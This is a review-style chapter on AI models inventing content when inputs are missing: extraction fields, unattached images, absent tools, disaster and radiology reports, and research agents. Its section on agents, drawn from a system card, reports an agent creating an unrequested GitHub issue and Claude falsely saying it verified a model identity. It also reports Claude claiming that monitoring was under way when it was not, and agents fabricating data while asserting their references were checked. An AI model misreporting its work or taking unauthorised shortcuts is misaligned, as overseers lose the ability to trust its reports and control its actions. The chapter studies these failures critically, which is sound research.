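### Forms filled in from published studies

Systematic reviews, which are ordinary work, offer a check on these artificial inputs. Researchers record the same details about each study they review, and they expect to write "not reported" for some details.

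Shah-Mohammadi, Im and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling sensor metadata extraction for exposure health using LLMs*, had GPT-4o fill in 38 fields about every sensor described in 20 health papers. They prompted it to enter "N/A" for missing information. Two experts identified 36 sensors and found that the papers left about 79% of the fields unreported. For example, no paper gave battery capacity or warranty length.

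GPT-4o missed seven of the sensors. For the other 29, it invented 39 values, or 3.5% of all fields. If those sensors had a typical share of gaps, it filled about 4.5% of the gaps with invented values. That is far below the rates for most of Usman's models with escape values, even though GPT-4o is older than GPT-5.5.

The difference shrinks if we count fabrications the same way in both studies. Usman counts a whole record as fabricated if it contains any invented value, and by that standard 18 of the 29 sensor records (62%) would count as fabricated. Each record had about 30 gaps, so even a low error rate per gap left most records with at least one false entry. The higher figure is the relevant one for anyone who relies on a whole record.

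The true rate may be somewhat higher, because in a few cases the experts accepted a plausible inference by GPT-4o and changed the reference answer to match. The published figures also conflict. Four sensors from one paper are each listed with four invented values and an accuracy of 97%, but that accuracy would allow only one error in 38 fields.

#### Questions that need interpretation

Models did worse when the questions called for judgment. Spillias, Ollerhead and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating generative AI for qualitative data extraction in community-based fisheries management literature*, asked 11 questions, such as how a fishing community makes decisions, about each of 33 papers. Human reviewers found no answer for 26% of the paper-question pairs.

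Elicit, a commercial tool for extracting information from research papers, answered all but one of the combinations, so it gave an answer in nearly every case where the reviewers had found none. GPT-4 Turbo had a false-positive rate of 15% (it gave an answer where the reviewers had found none) and a false-negative rate of 21% (it missed information they had found). Its prompt had told it to say when a paper contained nothing relevant. Some of the false positives may be correct, because the reviewers could have overlooked a passage. The researchers ran both tools in January 2024, so the rates are dated.

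The tools quoted passages from the papers to support their answers, and all but one of the quotations were genuine. Checking that the quotations exist would therefore have caught almost none of the false positives, so the reader has to check whether each passage answers the question.

In a small pilot, Forero and Nieminen (2026), *Using LLM-generated tools to extract information about reporting statistical software*, asked four free chatbots which statistical software five articles had used. Two of the articles were narrative reviews that had used none. Six of the eight answers about those reviews named a program anyway, and Gemini gave version numbers, SPSS 25.0 for one review and SPSS 29.0 for the other. The researchers gave the chatbots only the articles' identification numbers, so the chatbots may never have read the text. If so, they were answering without the source, like a scribe writing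 a note after the recording failed to upload.

The kind of report a model was trained on also seems to matter. *Data extraction methods for systematic review (semi)automation*, a regularly updated review of the field, describes models that were trained further on reports of randomised trials. When given other kinds of studies, these models invented the details that a trial report would contain, as the imitation argument predicts.

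#### Newer models and better scoring

Results for newer models are encouraging but incomplete. Vivekanantha, Kahlon and colleagues (2026), in *Automated data extraction for systematic reviews*, had GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro each fill in 384 fields from eight studies of repeat knee surgery in young patients. They counted "not reported" as correct where it applied. Both models were fully correct on 82% of the fields.

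GPT-5.2 gave an incorrect answer in 25 of the 384 fields (6.5%) and Gemini in 21 (5.5%). Even if all of these were invented entries for missing items, fabrication would have affected only a small share of the form. But the researchers do not state how many items were unreported, so readers cannot calculate how often the models invented an entry for a missing item. If only 50 items were unreported, for example, 25 invented entries would be a rate of 50%.

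Contextual AI's *ExtractBench* (2026), one of two benchmarks published that year under the same name, distinguishes in its scoring between a field with a value, a field marked null and a field missing from the output. If the correct entry is null and the model gives a value, the error is a hallucination. If there is a correct value and the field is missing from the output, the error is an omission.

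*ExtractBench* (Zhang, Lyjak and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of 370 business documents that gives credit for correctly returning null when a field is blank. Zhang and colleagues describe inventing a value for a blank field as the characteristic failure on dense forms. Their own company's product ranks first. The benchmark's main score treats an invented entry and a missed one in a single field as equally wrong, so a system that invents values could score the same as one that leaves real values out.

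### Forms that call for a made-up entry

Some developers tell the model what to enter when information is missing. In their prompt for *SO-Bench*, Feng and colleagues tell the model to use the schema's default for any required field it cannot read from the image. If there is no default, the model should enter a placeholder that the schema accepts, which for a closed list is the first value.

Applied to a made-up patient form, the rules would produce these entries:

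| Required field with no information | Entry under the rules |
|---|---|
| Name of referring doctor | # |
| Date of last visit | 1970-01-01 |
| Number of previous falls | 0 |
| Has a drug allergy | false |
| Smoking status: never, former or current | never |
| Pulse, with a permitted minimum of 30 | 30 |

A reader would probably recognise the first two as placeholders. The others look like findings, and a pulse of 30 could cause alarm. Because the rule selects the first value in the list of smoking statuses, adding "unknown" would help only if the designer put it first or made it the default.

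The same prompt also includes an instruction never to hallucinate values. Feng and colleagues evidently regard a fixed placeholder as different from an invented value. In a benchmark it is, because everyone who scores the answers knows the rule. Once someone stores the record without the rule, the placeholder is no different from an invented value. The researchers also applied these rules when they generated their data, so a model trained on that data could learn to enter "never" for a patient whose smoking nobody asked about.

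Other systems have a model fill gaps with plausible content by design. Ghali, Kulkarni and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Hardware Validation Test Plan Generation for Large Scale AI Datacenter Platforms*, describe a system that Meta and Binghamton University built to write test plans for data-centre equipment. One model copies known faults from engineering documents into standard records and leaves missing fields empty, specifically to avoid fabrication. A later model then fills them. If $\phi$ is a record and $F$ the set of fields it should have, the two steps are

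$$G(\phi) = \{f \in F : \phi[f] = \varnothing\}, \qquad \hat{\phi} = \text{fill}(\phi, G(\phi))$$

The first step lists the empty fields. The second uses the component type, the fault description and the rest of the record to generate an entry for each empty field. The model is not allowed to change existing entries.

Whether this is fabrication depends on the field. A model can propose a way to trigger a fault during a test, and an engineer can accept or reject it. But how the equipment detects that fault is a matter of fact, and a model without the specification can only guess.

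The system labels each test case as a whole as either taken from the source documents or generated by the model, so a case with a genuine fault description and a generated detection method counts as taken from the source. Ghali and colleagues report that all 68 such cases matched the documents, but their reviewers compared only the fault descriptions. Engineers reviewed the 42 entirely new cases and accepted 31, but the generated entries inside the older records received no separate score. A label on each field would let an engineer see which detection methods came from the specification and check the rest.

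## Experiments that remove an image, file or tool the task refers to

Sometimes an entire input is missing. For example, a patient might ask about a mole in a photo that failed to upload, or an analyst might ask a model to query a database it isn't connected to. Researchers can test such cases by leaving the item out and checking whether the model notices. Most of these tests use models that accept images as well as text.

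### Questions about images that nobody attached

Asadi and colleagues wrote 200 questions in 20 categories, including chest X-rays, tissue slides, licence plates and satellite views. One asks what type of fracture is visible in an X-ray. They gave models the questions without images or further instructions, except that they added "Answer based on the image" to a few ambiguous ones. GPT-5 graded the responses and counted one as a mirage only if it neither mentioned the missing image nor expressed any uncertainty.

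By this measure, the models, which included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, confidently described absent images more than 60% of the time on average, often in very specific detail. Gemini 3 Pro gave the number on a Texas licence plate as BYR 3342 and reported exactly 98 people in a crowd. For the same missing tissue slide, GPT-5 reported kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 reported heart muscle, and both listed the structures that would identify the tissue.

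Evaluators often tell a model to base its statements on the visual evidence, because this improves accuracy when there is an image. Asadi and colleagues found that adding such an instruction when the image was missing made models more likely to describe it anyway, and most did so 90–100% of the time.

The companies' chat products detected missing images more often than their models did through an API, the connection other software uses to reach a model. That advantage disappeared when the prompt included the line "Number of attachments: 1". Software for clinics and offices often relies on an API. If it adds the attachment count before confirming the upload, a failed upload would produce the same misleading prompt.

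#### Repeated requests for a diagnosis

Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro to describe and diagnose five kinds of medical image without supplying the images. The requests referred to a mole, a heart tracing, a brain scan, a chest X-ray and a pathology slide, and each was repeated 200 times. "Normal" and no diagnosis were among the most common single results, but responses naming a disease outnumbered them for every kind of image. The frequent diagnoses included melanoma, carcinoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment.

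This seems to conflict with the earlier example of a scribe that nearly always invents clear lungs, but both results could come from imitation. Most patients in ordinary notes have clear lungs, while medical images in textbooks and online case collections often show disease. If so, whether invented findings are reassuring or alarming depends on the documents in the training data. The pattern also varies within image types, since GPT-5 answered one question about a missing chest X-ray with a full report of normal findings.

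The experiment tested one model, with a prompt stating that there was one attachment and asking for a final diagnosis in a marked field. It therefore does not show how often a failed upload would lead to a false cancer diagnosis in practice.

#### Why accuracy fell when the model had to guess

To test whether a question needs its image, researchers often remove the image and tell the model to guess. Asadi and colleagues compared this method with removing the image without telling the model. GPT-5.1 was more accurate on all three of their multiple-choice benchmarks when the prompt did not mention the removal. On MMMU-Pro, which covers 30 academic subjects, it did better without the warning in 23 subjects, worse in five and equally well in two.

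The paper suggests that the model relies cautiously on obvious clues in the question when it treats the image as missing. When it answers as if it had an image, it also seems to use subtler patterns, such as regularities in how the benchmark's writers phrased their questions.

The result shows that a test that tells a model to guess can underestimate how much the model can answer from text alone. It is much weaker evidence that there are two separate mechanisms. The guessing prompt also asked for reasons, and the system prompt still told the model to answer from the image, so the contradictory instructions could have lowered accuracy by themselves. Asadi and colleagues tested only one model this way and acknowledge that they have not identified the mechanism. A cleaner experiment would be to tell the model that the image is missing, without asking it to guess, and to repeat the comparison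 with several wordings.

#### Correct answers without the image

Asadi and colleagues measured how much a model's benchmark results depend on images by calculating

$$\text{mirage score} = \frac{\text{accuracy without images}}{\text{accuracy with images}}$$

GPT-5.1 answered 456 of 1,042 microscopy questions (43.8%) correctly without the images, compared with 61.5% with them. Its mirage score, the share of its accuracy that it kept without images, was about 71%. Across six benchmarks, four leading models kept an average of 70–80% of their accuracy without images.

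The researchers then trained a small text-only model on 100,000 questions and answers about chest X-rays, without the images. On new questions from the same benchmark, it beat the leading image-reading models and scored more than 10% higher than radiologists, and it could also write plausible explanations. A correct answer with a convincing explanation is therefore poor evidence that the system received a scan, and a clinic that monitored only accuracy could overlook failed uploads. A better check is to run some cases with and without the image and see whether the answers change.

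### Scientific questions without their figures

Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Science Edge Evaluation*, ran a larger test that included models from autumn 2026. Its 1,116 questions are about experimental evidence in chemistry, biology and materials science, such as spectra, gels and microscope images. After removing or revising questions answerable from the text alone, the researchers gave the full set to 28 models without the images. The models cited the missing image and withheld an answer in 2,888 of 31,248 cases (9.2%).

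| Model | Accuracy with images | Accuracy without images | Withheld an answer because the image was missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.7 | 37.0% | 12.8% | 51.2% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 53.2% | 19.2% | 48.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.7% | 19.9% | 48.0% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 44.2% | 24.5% | 8.8% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 34.9% | 21.1% | 5.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 30.6% | 20.9% | 3.0% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 54.9% | 31.4% | 0.8% |

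More capable models were not reliably more likely to report a missing image. Gemini 4 Argon was the most accurate of the 28 models with images, but it almost always answered without them too. OpenAI's newer models did improve, from 15.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 48.0% for GPT-6 Astra.

GPT-6 Astra's 19.9% accuracy without images counts every withheld answer as wrong. On the questions it answered, it was correct about 38% of the time, compared with about 32% for Gemini 4 Argon. The two models had similar accuracy with images, so Astra probably withheld answers more often on questions that were hard to answer from the text alone.

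Han and colleagues caution that a model that answers without acknowledging the missing image is not necessarily hallucinating. The prompt told models to read the question and images carefully and to return an analysis and a final answer in JSON. Models could also use clues in the text, and they answered 21% of the questions correctly without images. A response that mentioned the missing image but still offered a guess counted as an answer. The 9.2% therefore measures how often models withheld an answer, and they may have noticed the missing image more often than that.

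Safety filters also lowered the acknowledgment rates of some Claude models, because a blocked response was empty and could not count as acknowledging the missing image. The filters blocked 500 of Opus 5.5's answers when the images were present. Even if they blocked as many without the images, Opus 5.5 would have declined to answer only about 5% of the remaining questions because the image was missing.

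### A missing part of a visible object

*MissingBench-Verified* (Guo, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can tell that an expected part is missing from an image they receive. The team removed one part from each of 118 pictures, such as the horizontal stabiliser from an aircraft's tail, using an AI image editor for most of them and checking every result by hand. Ten models then had to choose whether the part was clearly visible, visible but hard to see, or not visible.

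With the original pictures, the models correctly reported 93–98% of the time that the part was there. The table shows what five of them answered after the part was removed.

| Model | Not visible (correct) | Hard to see | Clearly visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 75.4% | 1.7% | 22.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 58.5% | 9.3% | 32.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 57.6% | 16.9% | 25.4% |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 47.5% | 0.8% | 51.7% |
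| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 44.1% | 39.8% | 16.1% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best score of the ten models and Claude Sonnet 4.6 the worst. But Sonnet was the least likely to call a missing part clearly visible, and most of its errors involved the "hard to see" option. Qwen 3.5 Flash scored slightly higher than Sonnet but was three times as likely to report a missing part as clearly visible. A reader who has to rely on the description would probably prefer Sonnet's errors.

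More reasoning did not help. GPT-5.2 was correct 65.3% of the time with reasoning turned off and 57.6% at the highest setting, a difference that could be due to chance. In another trial, a model cropped the aircraft picture to inspect the tail. The crop clearly showed that the stabiliser was missing, but the model concluded that it had cut the stabiliser off when cropping.

Guo and colleagues also gave the models a simulated object-detection result showing that the software had not found the part. This raised Kimi K2.5's score from 58.5% to as much as 76.3%, but several other models improved by less than 10 percentage points. The researchers conclude that models keep following their expectations even when outside evidence contradicts them.

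Some of that distrust may have been reasonable. The simulated result came with a low confidence score, which a model could take to mean that the result was uncertain. Real detectors also miss many objects. OWLv2, one of the detectors that Guo and colleagues tested, found fewer than half of the parts in the original pictures at its default setting.

The pictures were a small, hand-picked set, which Guo and colleagues use to study the error rather than to estimate how common it is. Still, this test resembles a clinical note more than the other tests do, because nearly all the expected content is present. The models also had a correct option, so the lack of an escape value can't explain their errors.

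### Anthropic's tests of missing tools and attachments

AI developers publish some tests of missing inputs in system cards, which describe how they evaluated a model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes two sets of 500 prompts. One set asks the model to do tasks that need a tool, such as running code, reading a file or querying a database, when no tool is connected. The honest response is to say that the tool is missing. The other set refers to missing context, such as an absent attachment, an unfilled placeholder in a template or an earlier conversation that never took place. The model should then ask for the missing material.

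*Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of part of the card, reports from the card's charts that Mythos Preview avoided fabrication on 84.8% of the tool prompts and 93.8% of the context prompts. It fabricated on the rest, about 76 tool prompts and 31 context prompts. The best earlier Claude models were Haiku 4.5 on the tool prompts (61.8%) and Sonnet 4.6 on the context prompts (80.8%). Earlier models often wrote out a command and a made-up result as if software had run it, whereas Mythos Preview might suggest a command for the user to run.

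Opus 4.6 avoided fabrication on 26.0% of the tool prompts, but Anthropic had selected prompts on which that model tended to fabricate. Comparing it with later models therefore exaggerates the improvement, and none of the rates measure how often people would encounter fabrication in ordinary use.

Later models kept improving on missing tools. *Anthropic says Claude Opus 4.7 has a 92% honesty rate, less sycophancy* (2026), a news article, gives a score of 89.5% for Opus 4.7. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, released in May, that model had the best result on missing tools. On missing context, it scored below Mythos Preview and slightly below Opus 4.7, although the confidence intervals overlapped.

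#### Why these results look better

Opus 4.8 did very well on Anthropic's tool prompts, but in Han and colleagues' test it reported that the image was missing and withheld an answer on only four of 1,116 questions (0.4%). Safety filters may explain part of this difference, and the rest probably comes from how the two tests work.

| | Anthropic's tool prompts | Han and colleagues' image questions |
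|---|---|---|
| What the prompt implies | Does not tell the model that it has any tools | Tells the model to read the images |
| What the model must return | May decline and suggest an alternative | An analysis and a final answer in JSON |
| What it can guess from | Usually very little | The question, and often a list of options |
| What counts as a failure | Inventing a result and leading the user to believe a tool ran | Any answer, even with a warning that the image is missing |

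Each of these differences makes Anthropic's test more favourable to the model. Training may also contribute, since Anthropic trains its models to avoid claiming abilities they do not have, and a developer can target the failures it finds in its own tests. An independent test with different prompts is less likely to match that training.

Anthropic's test of false premises provides some evidence that wording matters. It asks models about made-up concepts both directly ("Does X exist?") and indirectly, with a question that presupposes X is real ("How is X typically applied?"). A model fails if it rejects the premise in the direct question but accepts it in the indirect one, so the failures can't be due to ignorance. *Honesty & Hallucinations* reports honesty rates of 80.0% for Mythos Preview and 56.7% for Haiku 4.5. This fits the accepted-presupposition explanation above, although the test concerns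 missing facts rather than missing files.

Researchers could separate these causes by adding a required answer field to Anthropic's prompts, or by letting models respond to Han and colleagues' questions in prose. If Opus 4.8 then reported most of the missing images, the format and scoring would explain more of the difference than the kind of input.

### Agents that create a substitute

An agent can create a missing item as well as describe one. In one of Anthropic's tests, researchers give an agent an ordinary computer task that they have made impossible. For example, the task might be to tag a nonexistent issue on GitHub, a site where programmers store code and record problems. The agent should report that the issue is missing and wait for instructions, but it might instead create a new issue and tag it without telling the user.

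Anthropic found that Opus 4.8 took such unauthorised shortcuts less often than any previous Claude model, whether the system prompt encouraged or discouraged them. The measure covers several kinds of shortcut, so it does not give a separate rate for invented items. An invented GitHub issue could be harder to detect than an invented sentence because anyone who checks GitHub will find the issue there.

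In data analysis, the equivalent would be an agent that can't find a file of patient records, so it makes up plausible ones and runs the requested analysis on them. Every calculation could be correct even though nobody collected the data. As with the lecturer's sample note, the reader needs a label to know that the records are invented.

#### A warning lost between two agents

One case in the Opus 4.8 card shows how such a label can disappear. An Anthropic researcher asked Claude to confirm which model had produced a set of transcripts. A description file listed the model as Claude Haiku 4.5, but the researcher doubted it. Claude sent a second agent to look up the run that had produced the data. The second agent could not confirm the model from the run's identifier, so it guessed Opus 4.7 and warned that the guess was uncertain.

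Claude then told the researcher that the model was Opus 4.7 and that it had verified this itself, but it had checked only secondary details. The second agent had disclosed the gap, but the researcher was not told about it. A colleague who had generated the data later confirmed that the model was Haiku 4.5.

In another case, a user asked Claude to monitor proposed code changes until they passed their automated tests. Claude repeatedly reported that monitoring was under way when the agent doing it had stopped or had never started. The user kept finding failures that Claude had not mentioned. Claude wrote itself a rule about proper monitoring, then broke it several times. Its regular updates included a line on monitoring, which it kept filling in without checking.

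Anthropic's staff chose these examples from problems that users had flagged in about 5,600 sessions. The examples show that agents sometimes invent checks and status reports in real work, but a few selected cases can't show how often this happens.

A controlled test could give an agent an analysis task with the dataset removed, then record how often the agent generates substitute data and how often it discloses doing so. Disclosure should count only if it appears in the final report, because someone who reads only the results would not see a comment in the code or a message between agents.

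## Experiments with whole professional documents written from incomplete material

The writer of a long report may have good material for some sections and none for others. How models handle these gaps depends on the document. In disaster reports they mostly left out figures they had not been given, while in radiology reports they often invented comparisons with scans they had not seen.

### Disaster reports written from social media posts

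During a disaster, relief organisations publish situation reports about what people need, who is responding and how many people have died or lost their homes. In *Looking Complete Is Not Being Grounded*, Kumar (2026) had two DeepSeek models write such reports from English-language social media posts. Each report covered one day, and the model received up to 400 of that day's posts. Kumar compared 261 machine reports with 121 professional ones, covering Cyclone Idai, Hurricanes Irma and Maria, an earthquake in Mexico and floods in India.

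To measure completeness, Kumar used a list of 15 kinds of information, which a language model had helped to derive from 56 professional reports on Idai. The list includes casualties, damage, funding, access problems, and the report's own date and issuing organisation. A judging model scored each item as present (1), partial (0.5) or absent (0). If $s(d,z)$ is the score of report $d$ on item $z$, its completeness is the average:

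$$C(d) = \frac{1}{15}\sum_{z=1}^{15} s(d,z)$$

Gemini 3.7 Flash, acting as the judge, gave the best group of machine reports on Idai a score of 0.827 and the professional reports 0.821. The difference could easily be due to chance (95% confidence interval −0.049 to 0.059), and three other judges scored the professional reports higher. GPT-5.6 Luna, for example, gave them 0.845 and the best machine group 0.819. The judges read only the first 20,000 characters of each report, so they missed the end of 30 of the 56 professional reports on Idai. When Gemini read 12 long professional reports in full, their scores rose by an average of 0.056.

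The best group's reports covered the expected topics, which is unsurprising because their prompt listed the 15 items and asked for them as headings. The figures in the reports were much less complete. The table covers the three disasters that had enough official reports for a reliable comparison.

| | Idai | Irma | Maria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official figures that the machine reports also gave | 11.0% | 5.4% | 8.9% |
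| Official casualty figures that the machine reports also gave | 33.0% | 52.1% | 12.5% |
| Machine figures that matched the day's posts | 85.4% | 90.1% | 85.8% |
| Machine figures that matched the day's official report | 14.9% | 16.3% | 15.3% |

Most of the official figures were missing because the posts did not contain them, so a better model could not have recovered them from the same posts. A program found 14.3–19.6% of the official figures somewhere in the day's posts, but most of these matches seem to have been coincidences, where the same number referred to something else. Kumar checked 25 of the matches by hand, and only four were real. Of 50 official figures that the program could not find, 45 were indeed absent from the posts.

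Most of the numbers in the models' reports seem to have come from the posts rather than been invented. Exact matching found 85–90% of them in the posts, and 24 of the 25 automated matches that Kumar checked were real. The remaining 10–15% may include invented figures, but also totals and rounded numbers that exact matching would miss.

The reports had text under nearly every heading, so they looked complete even though they lacked most of the official figures. A death toll under the heading "Casualties" might come from an actual social media post, but a reader could easily mistake it for an agency's count. A similar confusion arises when the scribe moves a patient's own account into the examination section. Kumar recommends treating these draft reports as unverified and replacing their figures with ones from official sources.

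For every disaster and judge Kumar used, the machine reports also included their date, issuing organisation and update number less often than professional reports did. A model that filled every gap would have made these details up. However, the completeness score measures only whether a detail is present, so an invented update number would have received full credit.

#### What the models wrote when they had nothing to report

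Kumar did not publish the machine reports because some of them repeated phone numbers and email addresses from the posts, so readers can't see how the models worded sections they had no material for.

For reports written under the 15 headings, a program checked the sections that the judge had marked as present. It gave no credit to sections that were empty or said there was no information, and at most half credit to sections of fewer than eight words. The best group's score fell only from 0.827 to 0.824, so few of the credited sections were empty. But the check does not show how often the models flagged a gap, because the judge may already have marked sections saying "no information available" as absent.

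Common automatic scores would not have revealed the missing figures. BERTScore, which measures how similar a text is to a reference, tended to be lower for the more complete machine reports on all three main disasters, partly because those reports were longer. A developer who chose a system by its BERTScore could choose one that writes less complete reports.

The study used models from one company and a small sample of posts, about 77,000 out of 24 million. More of the official figures may have appeared elsewhere on social media. The models also had plenty of related material, which may have made them less likely to invent details than a model with no information to put in a form's required field.

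### Radiology reports that compare scans the model never saw

Radiologists often compare a new chest X-ray with an older one and write something like "heart size unchanged". Developers then train a model on these reports paired with only the new images. The model may write "heart size unchanged" even for a patient's first X-ray.

In *Improving Radiology Report Generation Systems by Removing Hallucinated References to Non-existent Priors*, Ramesh, Chi and Rajpurkar (2022) searched MIMIC-CXR, a large public collection of chest X-rays and reports. They found that 76.3% of the reports contained at least one of 18 words or word stems that often signal a comparison, such as "unchanged", "prior" and "stable". The share of reports that actually make a comparison is somewhat lower, since some matches, such as "degenerative changes in the spine", describe a condition. Existing systems had learned to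 imitate these comparisons, and one wrote "The cardiac and mediastinal silhouettes are stable" about a single X-ray.

Such a sentence is a fabrication even when it is true. It can also hide useful information, because the reader cannot tell from "unchanged" whether the heart is a normal size. A false report that a condition is stable could delay treatment.

#### Early attempts to remove the comparisons

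Ramesh and colleagues tried to remove comparisons from the training reports. They trained a small language model to label each word as one to keep or remove, then used it to edit the whole collection. This cut the number of comparison words by 68%. A reporting system retrained on the edited text scored slightly higher against reports from which medical annotators had removed the comparisons. The editing also reduced some sentences to fragments, such as "The cardiomediastinal and hilar contours".

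Deleting whole sentences from the training reports worked better. In *Improving Medical Visual Representations via Radiology Report Generation* (2023), 43.0% of a model's reports referred to earlier scans that it did not have. The researchers deleted every training sentence that their software recognised as such a reference and trained the model again. The invented references fell by 99.8%, while a measure of clinical accuracy fell by 4.0%. The same software counted the errors afterwards, so it would have missed any reference whose wording it did not recognise. Even so, this is strong evidence that the training reports caused most of the invented references.

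Banerjee, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization for Suppressing Hallucinated Prior Exams in Radiology Report Generation*, trained a model against the comparisons directly. They had GPT-4 rewrite 19,806 reports without them, so that "Consolidation has worsened" became "Consolidation is present". Each image $x$ then had a preferred report $y_w$, without comparisons, and a rejected one $y_l$, with them. Training increases this quantity:

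$$\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the probability the model in training assigns to a report, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability the original model assigned to it. The model learns to make the preferred report relatively more likely than it was before. Since most lines are the same in both reports, the researchers also tried giving the lines without comparisons a lower weight, $\gamma$. At $\gamma = 1$ all lines count equally, and at $\gamma = 0$ only the lines with comparisons count.

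The table shows the results for 1,383 X-ray studies, using a keyword search, and for 33 that a radiologist or radiology trainee reviewed.

| Model | Reports with a comparison (keyword search) | Reports with a comparison (reviewers) | Reports with a major error (reviewers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 51.6% | 33% | 64% |
| Trained further on the edited reports | 56.0% | 45% | 61% |
| Preference training, $\gamma = 1$ | 27.4% | 24% | 64% |
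| Preference training, $\gamma = 0.5$ | 20.9% | 18% | 85% |
| Preference training, $\gamma = 0$ | 25.2% | 18% | 70% |

Preference training roughly halved the share of reports with a comparison. The version with the fewest comparisons also produced the most reports with major errors (28 of 33, against 21 for the original model), but the sample is too small to show that the training caused the increase.

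Banerjee and colleagues conclude that cleaner data alone cannot solve the problem, because further training on the edited reports did not help. But GPT-4 had removed only about 60% of the comparisons, and the model had already been trained on the original reports. In the 2023 experiment, nearly all the detectable comparisons were deleted and training was restarted, which probably explains why it worked so much better.

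#### Showing the model when an earlier scan exists

A model trained on reports without comparisons cannot write a real one when an earlier scan is available, so more recent work tries to teach or control when comparisons appear. The simplest approach is to give the model the earlier scan, as with MAIRA-2, a reporting model described in *TRACE* (2026). This does not help with a patient's first X-ray, because there is no earlier scan to supply.

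In *Automated Structured Radiology Report Generation with Rich Clinical Context*, Kang, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained one copy of MedGemma-4B, a small medical model, on single images and another with whatever background was available, including the reason for the scan and up to two earlier studies. Some patients had no earlier studies, so the second copy could learn when a comparison was appropriate. They then tested both copies without any background.

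| Part of the report | Trained on single images | Trained with background |
|---|---|---|
| Findings | 22.9% contained a comparison | 10.7% |
| Impression (the summary) | 43.8% contained a comparison | 25.8% |

This fits the prediction that a model needs training examples showing when information is missing. The background also included other details, such as extra views of the chest, so the earlier studies may not explain all of the improvement. About a quarter of the summaries still contained a comparison, perhaps because some training reports compared the scan with one that was not in the dataset.

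In *Suppressing Prior-Comparison Hallucinations in Radiology Report Generation via Semantically Decoupled Latent Steering*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) used a method similar to the one that made models abstain on unanswerable questions. They shifted the model's internal activity away from comparisons with earlier scans while it wrote, without retraining it. A hospital could switch this off whenever an earlier scan was available. For BiomedGPT, a medical model, the average probability that a report contained a comparison, as estimated by a classifier, fell from 0.237 to 0.189. A score for naming the right conditions rose from 0.224 to 0.321. The method was less effective on LLaVA-Med, whose design is closer to that of general chat models.

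All these methods encourage a model to leave the comparison out, though a report might be more useful if it stated "no earlier scan available". The tests used by Banerjee and colleagues and by Kang and colleagues would even count "no prior scan available" as an error, because they treat any line or report containing the word "prior" as an invented comparison. Their rates therefore cannot show whether a model flagged the gap or invented a comparison.

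The rates also come from small specialised models. These models show how the error arises and that training can reduce it, but their rates are a poor guide to how often the large general models of late 2026 make it. GPT-5 wrote a full report on a chest X-ray that nobody had attached, which suggests that general models can make similar errors.

### Long reports by research agents

Research agents search the web over many steps and then write a long report with citations. *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) introduces FINDER, a benchmark of 100 research assignments with detailed instructions from experts. Some of them call for material that no search can supply. One asks for a software evaluation that includes user interviews, and another asks for a business analysis based on interviews with five to eight industry experts. An agent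 that can't interview anyone has to leave these parts out, explain why they are missing or make them up.

The researchers, who work with the electronics company OPPO, sorted the failures in about 1,000 reports into 14 types. The most common, at 18.95% of failures, was "strategic content fabrication", meaning plausible but unfounded methods, data or case studies. Although "strategic" suggests a deliberate plan, the study examined what the agents wrote and did not measure intent.

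In one example, Kimi K2 wrote that an investor's family fund had earned an audited return of 30.2% a year from 2003 to 2023. The researchers considered this a likely fabrication because private investors rarely publish such results. Their suspicion is reasonable, but checking the claim against a complete set of sources would give stronger evidence.

A report on corrosion inhibitors is a clearer example of a model filling a gap. Perplexity's agent planned 11 chapters around an analysis of publication databases, then recognised that it could not access them. It kept the plan and filled each section with its own content. Question-answering tests also found that models sometimes detect missing information and carry on anyway.

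#### How common the invention was

The 18.95% is a share of failures, so it does not mean that a fifth of the reports contained fabrications. The paper's scores give a rough idea of how often the agents failed. It converts the number of errors $E$ in 100 reports into a score:

$$S = 100\cos\left(\frac{E}{100}\cdot\frac{\pi}{2}\right)$$

For errors in writing the report, Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research scored 89.80 and Kimi K2 scored 20.28. Calculating back from these scores gives 29 and 87 errors, respectively. Across all the systems, about half of the errors in this category were fabrication, and the rest included repetition, poor structure and the wrong format. The two agents therefore probably differed a great deal in how often they fabricated, but the scores do not show a separate fabrication rate for each.

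Gemini 2.5 Flash assigned the failure labels. Its labels closely matched those of human experts on reports from two systems, but the comparison covered only the three broad groups of reasoning, retrieval and generation failures, so it does not show whether the model and the experts agreed on which reports contained fabrications. Some fabrications may also appear under other labels. For example, one report cited nonexistent database entries and included a statement that every reference had been cross-checked, and the researchers used it as an example of failed verification.

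Judging models can also mistake true details for invented ones. In a sample analysis that Zhang, Zhu and colleagues used to develop their categories, Gemini 2.5 Pro dismissed two dates in July 2025 as "entirely false future events". The paper appeared in December 2025, after both dates had passed. A judging model has to look such details up, because its knowledge may be older than the report.

#### Later evidence

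Newer tests suggest that models now have more trouble using information than finding it. In *DeepWeb-Bench* (2026), which tested nine leading models, failures to retrieve information accounted for 12–14% of errors. More than 70% were failures to work out an answer from the evidence or to match confidence to the evidence (calibration). An agent can therefore have good sources and still write a conclusion they do not support.

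Citations remain a weak point. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) describes DRACO, a test based on 100 tasks from real use of Perplexity. The best system scored 65% for citation quality and 68% for factual accuracy. Such scores can reflect misread or outdated sources as well as invented claims, so they do not measure how often an agent made something up to fill a gap. Invented sources have also appeared in published reports, where readers may assume someone has checked them.

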